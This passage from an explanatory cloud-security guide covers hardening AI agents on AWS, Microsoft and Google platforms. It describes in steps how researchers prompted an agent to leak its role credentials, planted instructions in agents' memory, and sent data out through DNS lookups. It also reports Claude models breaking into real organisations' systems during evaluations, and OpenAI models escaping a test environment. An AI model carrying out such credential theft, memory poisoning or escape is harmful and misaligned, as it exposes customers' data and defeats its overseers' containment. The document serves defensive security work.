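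AWS suggests adding the approval step with hooks in Strands, its toolkit for building agents. These hooks run code before a tool call. A persuasive message can't rewrite that code, but a malicious library in the same program might bypass it. For refunds, the payment system is a better place for the approval step, because it can reject any large refund that arrives without a clerk's approval. The clerk should see the order, amount and recipient from the payment system's records, since the agent's summary could be wrong or manipulated. The approval should apply only to those details. The retailer should avoid setting the approval threshold too low, because a clerk who approves hundreds of small refunds a day will probably stop reading them.

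The agencies also recommend just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions, which means that the agent receives the permission only when it needs it. For a large refund, this could work as follows:

1. The agent drafts the refund under a role that can't send money.
2. A clerk approves the order and the amount.
3. A separate program requests credentials for a refund role that last fifteen minutes, and adds a session policy that covers only the refund tool.
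4. The payment system accepts the approved refund and no other.
5. The credentials expire.

An attacker who took over the agent at midnight would have no refund permission. Ordinary temporary credentials protect less than this, because the metadata service keeps issuing new ones while the agent runs. Their expiry mainly helps against a thief who copies them and uses them elsewhere, and long-lived model keys lack even that protection. The agencies would also forbid agents to change their own permissions. If one agent passes authority to another, the grant should expire, and there should be a record of who gave what to whom.

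### Knowing which agents exist

The retailer can't give an agent a narrow role if nobody knows it exists. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a trusted registry that links each agent's identity to its approved roles. Staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are actually running, and the system should refuse access to any agent or key that isn't registered. If the retailer's registry lists twelve agents and the account has thirteen, someone has either skipped the approval or broken in.

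AWS offered a preview of its Agent Registry in April 2026. According to The Scale Factory, entries record an agent's owner and capabilities, an administrator approves them before colleagues can find them, and the registry can include agents that run on other clouds or in a company's own data centre. The registry is a useful catalogue, but the retailer would have to build its own permissions to refuse access to unlisted agents. The retailer can start with a simpler exercise that KBY Technologies recommends, listing every workload that calls a model through Bedrock and the role each one uses, which immediately shows any shared roles.

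Microsoft registers agents in Entra, its identity service, under a different type of identity from those used for people and ordinary applications. When it brought these identities to Foundry in late 2025, agents still in development shared one identity per project, and each received its own when the team published it. The permissions didn't carry over, so the team had to grant them again. This step is a good time to drop any permissions the agent needed only for testing.

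AWS previewed its equivalent, IAM for agents, at its re:Invent conference in December 2026. IAM (identity and access management) is the AWS service that handles roles and policies. *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) explains that companies had often let several programs share a role because it was hard to tell them apart, so one break-in exposed them all. The new feature uses SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. AWS compares a running program's environment with a template and, if the two match, issues the program a short-lived credential. The feature works with AgentCore's runtime and gateway and with EKS, a service for running packaged software.

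The credential can be a signed token, which lasts an hour at most, or a certificate, which lasts twelve hours unless an administrator shortens it. Twelve hours is long for a support agent whose conversations last a few minutes, so the retailer could cut it to one hour. The preview is free and available in all of AWS's commercial regions.

AWS says that companies want each agent to have "no more access than the person it's working for". An identity alone doesn't achieve that, because, as KBY Technologies notes, an agent with a broad role has all of that role's access whatever its identity. A preview can also change before its final release, so the retailer shouldn't make its baseline depend on one. Twelve ordinary roles with narrow policies would already give it most of the separation it needs.

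### When an agent misuses a permission it needs

The refund agent needs permission to send refunds, so least privilege can't remove that permission. A hidden instruction in a shopper's complaint could cause the agent to treat a delivered parcel as missing and refund a real order within its limit. The agent's identity is genuine, its role is correct and the gateway's rules allow the call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners compare a compromised agent to an insider threat because it can use its legitimate access to do harm while appearing to work normally.

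The retailer can limit the loss with business rules in the payment system. It could send refunds only to the card that paid for the order, which makes theft less attractive. It could also cap refunds without a clerk's approval at €50 each and 20 an hour, so an attacker who controlled the agent could cost the retailer at most €1,000 an hour. Over an unmonitored 48-hour weekend, the loss could still reach €48,000, so the retailer would also need a daily cap or someone on duty to stop the agent.

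## What happened when agents received broad default permissions?

Developers on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore can let a tool create an agent's role instead of writing a narrow one themselves. Five security companies published research on AgentCore's roles and credentials between 2025 and October 2026. In the most serious case, which Zenity Labs named AgentCorruption, a tool-created role gave one agent access to every other agent in the same account and region, so someone chatting with one public agent could reach them all. AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability.

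For such an attack, an attacker needs the temporary credentials of a single agent's execution role, and that role must have permissions broad enough to make the credentials worth stealing.

### The role that the starter toolkit created

The AgentCore starter toolkit sets up an agent in one step, creating the runtime, a memory store, an execution role and a repository for the agent's image (a package of its code and settings). Developers could let the toolkit create the role or supply their own, according to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*.

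Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, published its findings on the automatic role in April 2026. The role's policy used wildcards to name resources, so an agent with this role could download any image in the account, read and change any agent's memory, call any other agent, and run code in any code interpreter, an isolated environment where an agent runs code it has written. Unit 42 called the result "Agent God Mode".

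To open another agent's memory, an attacker needed the ID of its memory store, which is hard to guess. Unit 42 downloaded the other agent's image and found the ID in a file inside it, so the excessive permission on images removed the last protection around the memories.

The permission on code interpreters is easy to underestimate, because an interpreter acts under its own role. Suppose the retailer's reporting agent uses an interpreter that can read the sales database. The toolkit's role would let the support agent read the database by running code in that interpreter, even though the agent's policy doesn't mention any database.

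Torkura (2026), in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, repeated the attack with a hostile agent and a victim agent. All four routes worked, and the attack itself took less than a minute. Torkura notes that the interpreter route only helps an attacker who finds an interpreter with a more powerful role than the agent's own. His company, Mitigant, sells simulated attacks. Because he attached the broad role to the hostile agent himself, the test shows what the role allowed but not how many customers use it.

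### Other ways to use an agent's role

An attacker who already has some access to the account doesn't always have to trick an agent. *AWS AgentCore*, by Sonrai Security, a vendor of cloud permission tools, explains that a customer can create a custom code interpreter and give it a role. Any person or program with permission to run code in that interpreter can then use the role, whether or not an agent is involved. If the retailer's interpreter can read payroll files, an analyst with permission to run code in it can read them too.

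Sonrai Security also tested the interpreter's "Sandbox" setting, which restricts network access. Many calls to AWS services failed, but several storage operations still worked. A second Sonrai Security article, *Sandboxed to Compromised*, describes how the company obtained the role's credentials from the interpreter's metadata service. A filter checked submitted code for forbidden text, but the company found it trivial to evade.

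BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* covers four parts of AgentCore that supply credentials in this way: the runtime, the managed harness, the code interpreter and a browser that agents can operate. For the runtime and the harness, one permission is enough, because it lets the holder run commands directly in the agent's microVM without going through the model, which could otherwise refuse. AWS recommends withholding this permission from anyone who doesn't need it, but its ready-made policy for full access to AgentCore includes it.

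BeyondTrust sells tools for managing privileged access, but most of its remedies require no extra product. A company can deny the command permission across all its accounts and list the few exceptions. It can also create code interpreters and browsers without a role, which leaves no credentials in them to steal. The runtime and the harness always need a role, so the remedy for them is to narrow that role's permissions.

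Sonrai Security had complained that AgentCore didn't support resource policies, which would let a customer specify on the code interpreter itself who may use it. AWS has since added resource policies for the runtime and the gateway, as Kamino's *[Update] I tried Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime after it added support* noted in December 2025. Kamino doesn't mention code interpreters, which were the subject of Sonrai's complaint.

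### AgentCorruption: from one public agent to all of them

Zenity Labs published AgentCorruption on 8 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *AgentCorruption*, describes an attack that worked roughly like this:

1. The researchers built a simple agent with an ordinary tool for making web requests. In the chat, they asked it to fetch its role's credentials from the metadata service and send them to an outside server, and it did.
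2. They used the credentials on their own computer. AWS accepted them there, because temporary credentials also work outside the platform.
3. The default role covered AgentCore resources throughout the region, so the researchers could find the other agents, copy their code and read their conversations.
4. They wrote instructions into the other agents' long-term memory.

In Cornelißen's view, only the first step was new. Cloud teams have known for years that an attacker can steal a role's credentials from a metadata service, but in this case a sentence typed into a chat window was enough to get them.

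The first step depends on the agent's tools. A support agent that can only look up orders can't fetch the credentials, however persuasive the shopper is. Zenity Labs argues that "the isolation failure is at the platform level, not the tool level", because any tool that can send outgoing requests can reach the metadata service. This is a good reason not to rely on limiting the agent's tools, especially since a malicious software library doesn't need them. Attackers can also exploit software flaws, such as those that *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in AgentCore's development kit.

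The table shows what Zenity Labs did with each group of permissions in the default role.

| Permission in the default role | What it exposed |
|---|---|
| List groups of logs | The agents in the region and the IDs of their memory stores |
| Download images from any repository | Every agent's source code and anything else in its image |
| Call any agent | Internal agents that should never have been public |
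| List users, sessions and events in memory | Private conversations of all users |
| Create and delete events in memory | Conversation history and long-term memory, where changes outlast the stolen credentials |
| Retrieve stored secrets | Keys and login secrets for connected services |

This list overlaps with Unit 42's, but only Unit 42 found access to code interpreters, and only Zenity Labs found access to stored secrets. Unit 42 got the memory IDs from an image, while Zenity Labs got them from the names of logs. Removing the IDs from images would have blocked only Unit 42's method, so limiting access to the memory stores is the more reliable fix.

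The stored secrets could extend the damage beyond AWS. If the retailer stores a key for its parcel company's system there, a thief could use that key to read delivery addresses. The key might keep working long after the role's credentials expired, until someone at the retailer replaced it.

### Why the damage can last in memory

Zenity Labs used the entries it planted to tell each agent to open a web address before every answer and follow the instructions there. The attacker controls that address and can change the instructions at any time without entering the account again. Users would see nothing unusual, because they would still be talking to the company's agent.

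Torkura reproduced this kind of tampering by adding one event to the victim's memory, with an instruction to leak its future replies. AgentCore regularly condenses events into longer-lasting records, and it did so with this one, so the instruction carried over into later sessions.

Suppose an attacker plants a note in the refund agent's memory saying that the finance team has waived the usual checks for a particular customer. The retailer discovers the break-in the same afternoon and gives the support agent a new role, so the stolen credentials stop working within hours. But the refund agent still has the note and may approve that customer's refunds for weeks. The limits in the payment system would cap the loss but wouldn't remove the note.

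After credentials are stolen, the retailer therefore has to examine every memory store that the stolen role could change, which means all twelve if it is a default role. Torkura found that AWS's activity log hides the content of memory entries, so finding the planted text may be slow. Restoring each store from a copy made before the break-in would be easier, if the retailer has one.

### What AWS changed, and when

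Unit 42 reported the toolkit's roles to AWS eight weeks before Zenity Labs reported the default role. The Zenity Labs dates below come from Zenity Labs itself, as Cornelißen gives them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Unit 42 reports the toolkit's roles to AWS |
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity Labs reports that agents can reach their role's credentials |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity Labs sends a second report, about the broad default role |
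| 28 January 2026 | AWS sends Unit 42 clarifications about its findings |
| 14 February 2026 | New agents start with a stricter metadata service |
| 25 February 2026 | AWS tells Zenity Labs that it is working on the cause; the role is unchanged |
| 12 April 2026 | AWS closes the first Zenity Labs report as "informative" |
| 22 June 2026 | Zenity Labs checks again and finds the role's permissions unchanged |
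| 29 September 2026 | Zenity Labs finds the role considerably restricted |
| 8 October 2026 | Zenity Labs publishes its research |

AWS took more than five months to narrow the role after Zenity Labs reported it, somewhere between 161 and 260 days. Zenity Labs doesn't know the exact date of the change, only that it came after 22 June and by 29 September. Zenity Labs found the narrower role 278 days after its first report, but that report was about the credentials, and it didn't report the role until 18 days later.

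The February change addressed the first step of the attack. Unit 42 had found that the runtime's metadata service didn't require a session token, and called this a "critical security regression". The stricter version requires a program to obtain a token before requesting credentials. This is harder to do through a simple web-request tool, but it does little to stop an attacker who can run code. In a May 2026 test, three months after the change, BeyondTrust obtained credentials from the stricter version.

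The later change to the role did more to limit the damage. By 29 September, an agent with the default role could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or retrieve stored secrets. Neither change necessarily protects a company that deployed its agents earlier. AWS introduced the stricter metadata service for new deployments, and an existing role in a customer's account may keep its old policy, so the retailer should check each agent's live settings.

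### Was the default role a vulnerability?

An AWS spokesperson told reporters that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". AWS had also told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles "should never be used in a production system." In AWS's view, the cloud enforced the permissions correctly, and a customer who launched an agent with a test role made a mistake.

Part of this is convincing. AWS's security guide for the runtime documents this access to credentials, which virtual machines on AWS have allowed for years. The toolkit let developers choose their own role. The role's policy allowed every call in the attacks, so the attackers didn't break the permission system.

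The claim that AWS had documented the risk is weaker for early customers. AWS didn't add the warning that the default roles are "designed for development and testing purposes" until after Unit 42's report. In September 2025, AWS's *Get started with the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore starter toolkit* labelled the toolkit's default deployment mode "RECOMMENDED" and "Suitable for production". The label applied to how the toolkit builds and hosts an agent, not to the role. But the same launch step also created the role unless the developer supplied one, so a developer could easily have thought the label covered both.

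AWS now steers customers from the starter toolkit to a newer program, the AgentCore CLI, but in April 2026 it attached the same warning to the policies that the CLI creates. By June, AWS was telling customers to write custom least-privilege policies for production.

The researchers argue that defaults reach production whatever the documentation advises. This is plausible because an agent with too many permissions still works, so nothing prompts a developer to replace the role before launch, while a lack of permissions shows up in the first test. BeyondTrust reports that customers often add permissions to the default roles that AWS's web console creates, which suggests that some companies keep these roles for real work.

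Still, the researchers don't report how many production agents use default roles. Unit 42, Zenity Labs and Torkura all attacked agents they had set up themselves, and none of them describes a customer who lost data this way. They also have commercial interests. Zenity (2025), the parent company of Zenity Labs, announced a security product for AgentCore on 2 December 2025, about three weeks before its first report to AWS. Palo Alto Networks advertises its own products in the article on the toolkit's roles. These interests could affect how common they think the problem is, but the technical findings don't depend on them. AWS has confirmed that the toolkit's roles were too broad, and Torkura reproduced the attack.

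The strongest point against AWS is that the toolkit could have limited the role to the agent's own memory store and image repository, since it created them along with the role. AWS eventually restricted the default role. That doesn't necessarily mean it was admitting to a vulnerability, but it suggests that the earlier breadth was mainly a convenience. AWS was entitled to leave the final role to its customers, but a narrow default that they could extend would have been safer, because developers notice a missing permission much sooner than an unnecessary one.

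Whoever was right, the retailer's baseline can bar any agent from going live with a tool-generated role until someone has reviewed the role and removed every permission on other agents' resources. A reviewer can check this before launch, and the rule also covers tools from other providers.

### The same attack on the retailer's twelve agents

Suppose the retailer's support agent has a general web-request tool, which it uses to check parcel-tracking pages. An attacker obtains the agent role's credentials through the chat window and uses them elsewhere. The damage depends on how the retailer set up its roles and accounts. The table compares three arrangements, using the default role as it was before AWS restricted it.

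| What the attacker gains | Default roles, one account | One narrow role per agent, one account | Default roles, support agent in its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents whose code the attacker can copy | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory stores the attacker can read | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory stores the attacker can change | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Other agents the attacker can call | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Stored secrets the attacker can retrieve | All in the region | Only those the support agent needs | All in the support agent's account and region |

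With default roles in one account, the attacker can call the refund agent directly and ask for refunds. Only the payment system's refund caps would still limit the loss. Afterwards, the retailer would have to inspect the memory stores and replace every key it kept in that region.

Narrow roles confine the attacker to the support agent's own resources. These still include its stored conversations and its memory, where the attacker can plant instructions because the agent needs permission to write there. Orders are safer if the order tool requires each shopper's signed token, which the role's credentials don't provide.

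A separate account gives almost the same result for this attack, even with a default role, because the account contains no other agents for an attacker to reach. The retailer must create a connection to the order system in the main account, and an attacker can use whatever that connection allows. The protection also weakens if a colleague later adds a second public agent to the separate account, since each agent's default role would then cover the other.

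Moving the support agent does not protect the eleven agents that remain. An attacker might use a hidden instruction in a supplier's document to take over the stock-keeping agent, which never talks to the public. If the eleven agents still have default roles, the attacker could read and change eleven memory stores and call ten other agents, including the one that issues refunds.

Narrow roles should therefore come first, because they protect all twelve agents wherever the attack begins. A separate account for the support agent is a useful second step, although it adds another set of settings, logs and bills to manage. If someone later puts a wildcard in the support agent's policy by mistake, an attacker could still reach only what the retailer keeps in that account or has deliberately connected to it.

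## What should an agent be able to reach over the network?

In the AgentCorruption attack, Zenity Labs could send an agent's credentials to an outside server because no network rule blocked the connection. A baseline therefore needs network rules as well as narrow roles. The rules cover who can call the agent, what the agent can call, and what separates it from other workloads on the same platform. A company can secure one of these and leave the other two open without noticing.

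### Who can call the agent

An agent on AgentCore Runtime has a public internet address by default, according to AWS's *Network connectivity patterns for agents deployed on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime*. Anyone can try to connect, but callers have to log in. Customers can connect the agent to their private network so that it can reach private databases, but its public address stays open.

To close that address, the retailer needs a private endpoint, an address inside its own network that leads to one cloud service without crossing the public internet. The website would call the support agent through the endpoint, and a resource policy on the agent would make AWS refuse calls from anywhere else. Shoppers would notice no difference, since they only contact the website. But a thief who copied the website's credentials to a laptop could no longer use them to call the agent.

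A setting in Microsoft Foundry controls whether it accepts incoming calls from anywhere, only from listed addresses, or only through a private endpoint. Foundry handles outgoing traffic separately, so a reviewer has to check both.

### What the agent can call

Egress controls are rules that limit which outside addresses a workload may contact. The safest form is an allow-list, which blocks every destination not on it.

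The simplest rules allow or block traffic by network address and port. For an agent that queries a database, AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* recommends one outgoing rule, which allows traffic to that database on its usual port, and no incoming rules. However, agents with the same network settings share a network interface, so if all twelve of the retailer's agents have the same settings, a rule that lets the refund agent reach the payment system also lets the support agent reach it.

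Rules based on IP addresses work badly for outside websites, whose addresses change, but a firewall can filter by domain name instead. *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026), an AWS guide reposted by HKU SPACE, describes a firewall that reads the server name a program announces when it opens an encrypted connection. The firewall refuses any name that isn't on an approved list and logs the attempt. Because the program supplies the name, hostile code could announce a permitted one while connecting somewhere else. The guide presents this filter as a first layer, to combine with others.

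A proxy is a separate server that makes outside connections for the agent, so the agent needs no internet route of its own. Google's version, Agent Gateway, checks each agent's identity and refuses destinations that aren't in a registry. Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to VPC network* starts with a dry run, in which the gateway only logs the requests it would have refused. The dry-run settings also let requests through if the checking service doesn't respond. That is sensible for a trial, but the retailer's final settings should refuse such requests.

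A private endpoint also needs limits, because an attacker can rent space on the same cloud service the retailer uses. If the support agent can reach all of AWS's storage service, hostile code could copy orders into the attacker's bucket without using the public internet. AWS's guide to private networks shows how to restrict the storage endpoint to named buckets and read-only access.

Google addresses this problem with VPC Service Controls, which puts a perimeter around a customer's projects. Bhangale (2026), in *Securing agentic AI with perimeter guardrails*, gives the example of an agent that copies a dataset to an outsider's project. A firewall allows the copy because it looks like ordinary traffic to Google's database service, and the permission system allows it because the account is authorised. The perimeter checks which project will receive the data and blocks the copy. Bhangale is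 a product manager at Google Cloud and doesn't report a test, but the other two controls do have this gap.

### The defaults on the three platforms

All three platforms leave outgoing traffic open unless the customer chooses otherwise.

| | AWS AgentCore Runtime | Microsoft Foundry Agent Service | Google Agent Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing traffic by default | Open internet | Open internet | Open internet |
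| Private-network option | The agent joins the customer's network, with no internet unless the customer adds a route | A network that Microsoft runs, or the customer's own | A private link into the customer's network, with no internet unless the customer adds a route such as a proxy |
| Filtering by domain name | A firewall that the customer adds | A managed firewall, for web ports only | The customer's proxy |
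| Restricting incoming calls | Resource policy and private endpoint | Public-access setting and private endpoint | VPC Service Controls perimeter |

The Google column combines Google Cloud's *Using Private Service Connect interface with Agent Runtime* with *Vertex AI Agent Engine Networking Overview*, a guide on Google's developer forum that uses the product's old name. A perimeter also cuts off the agent's internet access. To restore it, the customer has to build a route through its own network.

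Some of these choices are hard to reverse. On Foundry, a customer that restricts agents to approved destinations can't later switch to open internet access or turn off the Microsoft-run network. For agents that run the customer's own code, Microsoft's *Agent Service and network access* adds that the customer must connect its own network when it creates the Foundry account. On Google's platform, changing the private link requires recreating the agent. The retailer should settle its network rules before it builds anything.

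Microsoft and a firewall vendor disagree about whether agents using Foundry's private networking option can reach the internet freely. Microsoft (2026) advertises "no public egress" for agents in a customer's own network. Aviatrix's *Contain Azure AI Foundry Agents*, which promotes the company's egress firewall, says the same arrangement leaves an uncontrolled path to the internet. Microsoft's *Deep dive into Foundry Agent Service networking* may explain the difference. An agent that runs the customer's code sends tool calls through a proxy, but its other traffic goes directly into the customer's network. The customer's routes and firewall determine where that traffic can go, so a customer that hasn't set any up could well have the open path Aviatrix describes.

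### Name lookups as a way out

Before a program connects to a website, it looks up the site's numerical address through the domain name system (DNS). Firewalls often let these lookups through because so much software depends on them, but a lookup can also carry data. If hostile code looks up a name that contains a stolen password and ends in the attacker's domain, the lookup reaches the attacker's name server, which can send instructions back in its reply. This works even when the code can't open a connection to that server.

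BeyondTrust (2026) found this route in the Sandbox mode of AgentCore's code interpreter, which AWS had described as "complete isolation with no external access". The attacker first had to get code into the interpreter, for example through a prompt injection in a spreadsheet. The interpreter's role also had to give access to something worth stealing. In BeyondTrust's test, the role could read a storage bucket, and the researchers copied out an invented customer list and passwords. A second security vendor, Unit 42, found the same route.

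AWS reproduced the problem within days of the report in September 2025. It deployed a fix on 1 November, rolled it back, and in December decided to change the documentation instead. AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected", because Sandbox mode needs name lookups to reach the storage service. BeyondTrust published its research on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the route on 15 April, 226 days after the first report.

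AWS had a point about storage, but reaching one AWS service doesn't require looking up every domain on the internet. The April fix suggests that AWS could have restricted the lookups earlier. Before the fix, customers could protect themselves by running the interpreter in their own network with a DNS firewall that resolves only approved names. A narrow role would also have limited what an attacker could steal. AWS's own compliance rule, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, rejects both Public and Sandbox modes, which is a good reason for the retailer to require a private network too.

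Logging lookups also helps. Each lookup in BeyondTrust's test carried about 45 characters of data, so sending out a 45,000-character customer list would take about a thousand lookups, all ending in the same unfamiliar domain. The retailer should check this route on other platforms too. In Google's Agent Gateway example, lookups for names outside the customer's listed domains still go to a public resolver, although the customer can log lookups in its own network.

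### What a session token stops

Firewalls do little to protect the metadata service, because the agent's code reaches it from inside its own machine. AWS now requires a session token for new agents, which stops server-side request forgery, where someone tricks a program into fetching an address it shouldn't. The token works because the attacker usually controls only the address, and getting a token takes a different type of request.

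BeyondTrust's May test showed that hostile code already running in the machine can still request a token. According to Unit 42, the code interpreter and browser tools still offered both the old and the stricter version of the service by default after AWS's February change. On older agents, the customer has to switch off the old version, and the baseline should require that step.

### What separates one agent from another

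A container packages software with its own files but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with other containers on the same machine. A small virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker has to break through a stronger barrier to get out. Projects and accounts separate resources and permissions at a higher level.

| Boundary | What it separates | What can still cross it |
|---|---|---|
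| Container | Files and running programs | An attack on the shared kernel |
| Small virtual machine | Kernel and memory as well | Anything that the role and the network rules allow |
| Google Cloud project | Resources and permissions | Permissions inherited from above, and connections between projects |
| AWS account | Resources and permissions | Connections and permissions that the customer creates between accounts |

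BeyondTrust's article criticised the name lookups but praised AgentCore's small virtual machines. Foundry also gives each agent that runs the customer's code a small virtual machine. But all the agents in a Foundry project send their tool calls through one shared proxy, so a firewall that filters by address can't distinguish the refund agent's calls from the support agent's. The retailer could put the refund agent in its own project.

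Google's Dialogflow CX, a service for building customer-service chatbots, did not isolate agents in the same project from one another. Developers can add small programs, called Code Blocks, to an agent's script. *Rogue Agent* (2026), from the data-security vendor Varonis, reports that Google ran the Code Blocks of every agent in a project in one shared environment, where any Code Block could change the system's files. Someone with permission to edit a single agent could therefore replace the program that ran the Code Blocks for every agent in the project.

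In their own test project, the researchers could read conversations and send replies that appeared to come from the chatbot, including false requests to log in again. They could then restore the original Code Block, and Google's logs didn't record the replacement. Google had put all the agents with Code Blocks in the same container, so the attack didn't have to break out of one. Agents without Code Blocks didn't share that environment, which is consistent with the statement in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) that interference with other chatbots was possible "in some cases".

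Egress control also failed. The environment could contact any internet address, even when the customer had placed the agent inside a VPC Service Controls perimeter, because Google ran the environment outside that perimeter. Customers could not see or change this. Bhangale's argument for perimeters is sound in principle, but a perimeter protects only the parts of a service that the provider has put inside it.

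Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and completed it in June. Both companies advise customers to look for suspicious changes to their agents' scripts. Varonis knows of no attack before the fix, but one could have gone unnoticed because the logs did not record the most important step. However, Varonis sells monitoring products, so it benefits from stressing how hard the attack was to detect.

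Putting the agents in separate projects would have limited the damage, because agents shared the environment only within a project. Giving fewer people editing rights would have made the attack less likely. The Hacker News (2026) observes that permission to edit content was in effect permission to run code. If the retailer had built all twelve agents this way in one project, an employee who could correct the wording of the returns policy could have taken over the refund agent's conversations.

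### Closed environments that turned out to be open

A misconfiguration can leave an agent connected to the network when everyone believes it is isolated. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the environments were connected, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

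Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which covers the first three cases, reports that neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records. Anthropic also faults its models for recklessness, but believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the isolation had worked. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Even correct settings might not be enough, since OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment in July through a previously unknown flaw.

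The retailer should test its own isolation in the same way, from inside each agent's runtime and with the agent's real role. A tester at haitmg.pl, a personal blog, ran one script in all three network modes of AgentCore's code interpreter. The script looked up hostnames inside and outside AWS, tried to connect to them, called a cloud service and contacted the metadata service. The retailer could add attempts to reach the refund tool and another agent. It should also include calls that are allowed, such as one to the order lookup, because if every attempt fails, the script may be broken.

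The retailer has to check for name lookups at the receiving end. In BeyondTrust's first test, the connection appeared to fail, but the lookup had already reached the researchers' server. The retailer can test with a domain it owns and see whether any lookups arrive. It should run the whole test before launch and after every network change, and can use automated checks to monitor the settings in between.

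### Egress rules for the support agent

The retailer should replace the support agent's general web-request tool with a small tracking service that accepts a tracking number, contacts the parcel company's domain and returns the delivery status. The agent then needs no internet access at all, and the retailer can apply these rules to it:

| Destination | Rule |
|---|---|
| The model and the agent's own memory store | Allow, through private endpoints |
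| The gateway for order lookup and parcel tracking | Allow, through a private endpoint |
| The returns documents | Allow reading, from that store only |
| AWS's storage for agent images | Allow reading, from that bucket only |
| The log service | Allow, through a private endpoint |
| Name lookups | Allow only for the services above |
| Payment system, other agents and staff network | Refuse and log |
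| Everything else, including the public internet | Refuse and log |

The tracking service gets its own rule, which allows one domain. The service should also reject any input that isn't a well-formed tracking number, or hostile code could use that field to pass data to the parcel company's website.

These rules would have stopped Zenity Labs' agent from sending its credentials to an outside server, but they don't cover the chat itself. An attacker posing as a shopper can try to make the agent include the credentials in its answer, which has to leave the network. The retailer can make stolen credentials less useful with resource policies that accept calls to its agents and gateway only from its own network.

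### Agents that have to browse the web

Suppose one of the eleven staff agents compares competitors' prices. AWS's browser tool needs an internet connection, so the retailer can't simply apply the support agent's rules. Any page the agent opens could contain a prompt injection, and any address it visits could leak data, because a web address can include text that the site's owner will see.

The retailer should first check how much of the web the agent needs. If it follows 40 shops, an allow-list of 40 domains is enough, and someone can add a new shop in minutes. Filtering by domain costs money and takes work. Foundry charges for the firewall that enforces its domain rules, and each Foundry account needs its own firewall. On Google's platform, the customer may have to run a proxy, and one user on the developer forum found that the private link had cut an agent off from Datadog, an outside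 monitoring service.

If the agent must be able to follow links to any site, the retailer can run it in a separate account with no customer data, no shared memory and no tools that change anything, so that it has little to leak. A fetching service could open only links that came from search results or a member of staff, which makes it harder for the agent to send data out by putting it in a URL. The agent could then pass on only a product number and a price, since a number leaves no room for hidden instructions. A malicious page could still supply a false price, so one of the retailer's buyers should check any unusual change before the retailer adjusts its own price.

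## How should prompts, retrieved documents, memory and secrets be protected?

Network rules can stop an agent from sending data to outsiders, but copies of the data build up inside the system. When a shopper asks the retailer's support agent about a parcel, her address may end up in the prompt, the order tool's result, the answer and the agent's memory. Deleting the order from the database leaves those copies in place.

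### Where the data settles

| Data | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | The agent's code, and sometimes the provider's or model maker's reviewers | From no storage at all to 90 days at the provider, often longer in the retailer's own logs |
| Fine-tuning data (examples for further training of a model) | Anyone with access to the training files; users of the tuned model may extract parts | Until the retailer deletes both the files and the model |
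| Retrieval index | Any role that may search it | Until the retailer deletes or rebuilds it |
| Agent memory | Any role with permission to read the store | One session, or until expiry or deletion for long-term memory |
| Tool results | The agent's code and the model | One session, unless the code saves them to memory or logs |
| Stored secrets | Any role that may retrieve them | Until someone replaces them |

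Some of these copies exist only because storage is on by default. Google's Interactions API, one way to call a model on its platform, stores the conversation unless the developer turns storage off. Bedrock's Responses API does the same under most retention settings. Google's Deep Research agent keeps session data for seven days, and customers can delete the data early but can't disable the storage.

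Personal data can also end up in places customers may overlook. AWS's *Data protection* warns customers not to put email addresses in tags or name fields, because that text may appear in billing or diagnostic logs.

The retailer should set each data store's retention period to suit its purpose. If shoppers have 30 days to return shoes, the support agent has little reason to keep their addresses for a year.

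### What encryption protects, and what a customer's own key adds

Encryption in transit protects data moving between machines, and encryption at rest protects data on disk, so someone who taps the connection or steals the disk gets unreadable text. AWS requires at least version 1.2 of TLS, the standard protocol for encrypting connections, and recommends version 1.3. AWS and Microsoft encrypt stored data by default with keys they manage.

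With a customer-managed key, the customer decides who may use the key and when to replace it. AWS's *Security Hub CSPM controls for Amazon Bedrock* recommends one for the documents that feed a retrieval index, and mentions that the customer can then audit the key's use in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. The retailer would gain three things:

- Revocation: if it disables the key, everything encrypted under it becomes unreadable, including backups that a thief has copied.
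- A record of use: the log shows which identity used the key and when.
- Separation of duties: an administrator who manages the storage can't read the contents without separate permission to use the key.

None of this stops an agent that has permission to read the data. When the support agent opens its memory, the storage service checks the agent's role, has the key service decrypt the record and returns plain text. Anyone who steals the role's credentials or manipulates the agent through prompt injection can get the same plain text. Revoking the key would stop them, but it would also prevent the support agent from reading its memory.

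Giving each agent its own key can still help. Suppose someone mistakenly puts a wildcard in the support agent's storage policy. If only the refund agent's role may use the key to the refund agent's memory, the support agent still can't read that memory. The retailer should test this, because some managed services use the key on behalf of any caller the storage policy allows.

Customer-managed keys may also not cover every copy of the data. Google doesn't use them for its abuse-monitoring logs or for cached data it writes to disk when memory runs out. Microsoft warns that some preview features don't support them.

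### How a retrieval index can leak documents

To build a retrieval index, a program reads the company's files, cuts them into passages and stores each passage with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The agent then searches for the passages closest in meaning to a question. The program usually runs under a role that can open every file. Unless it copies each file's permissions along with the text, the index has no record of who may read each passage. A warehouse worker who asks a staff agent about overtime could then receive a passage from a manager's salary review, a file the worker can't open.

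Microsoft advises customers to restrict data by workload and user group. A company can do this in a retrieval system by filtering each search by user or building separate indexes.

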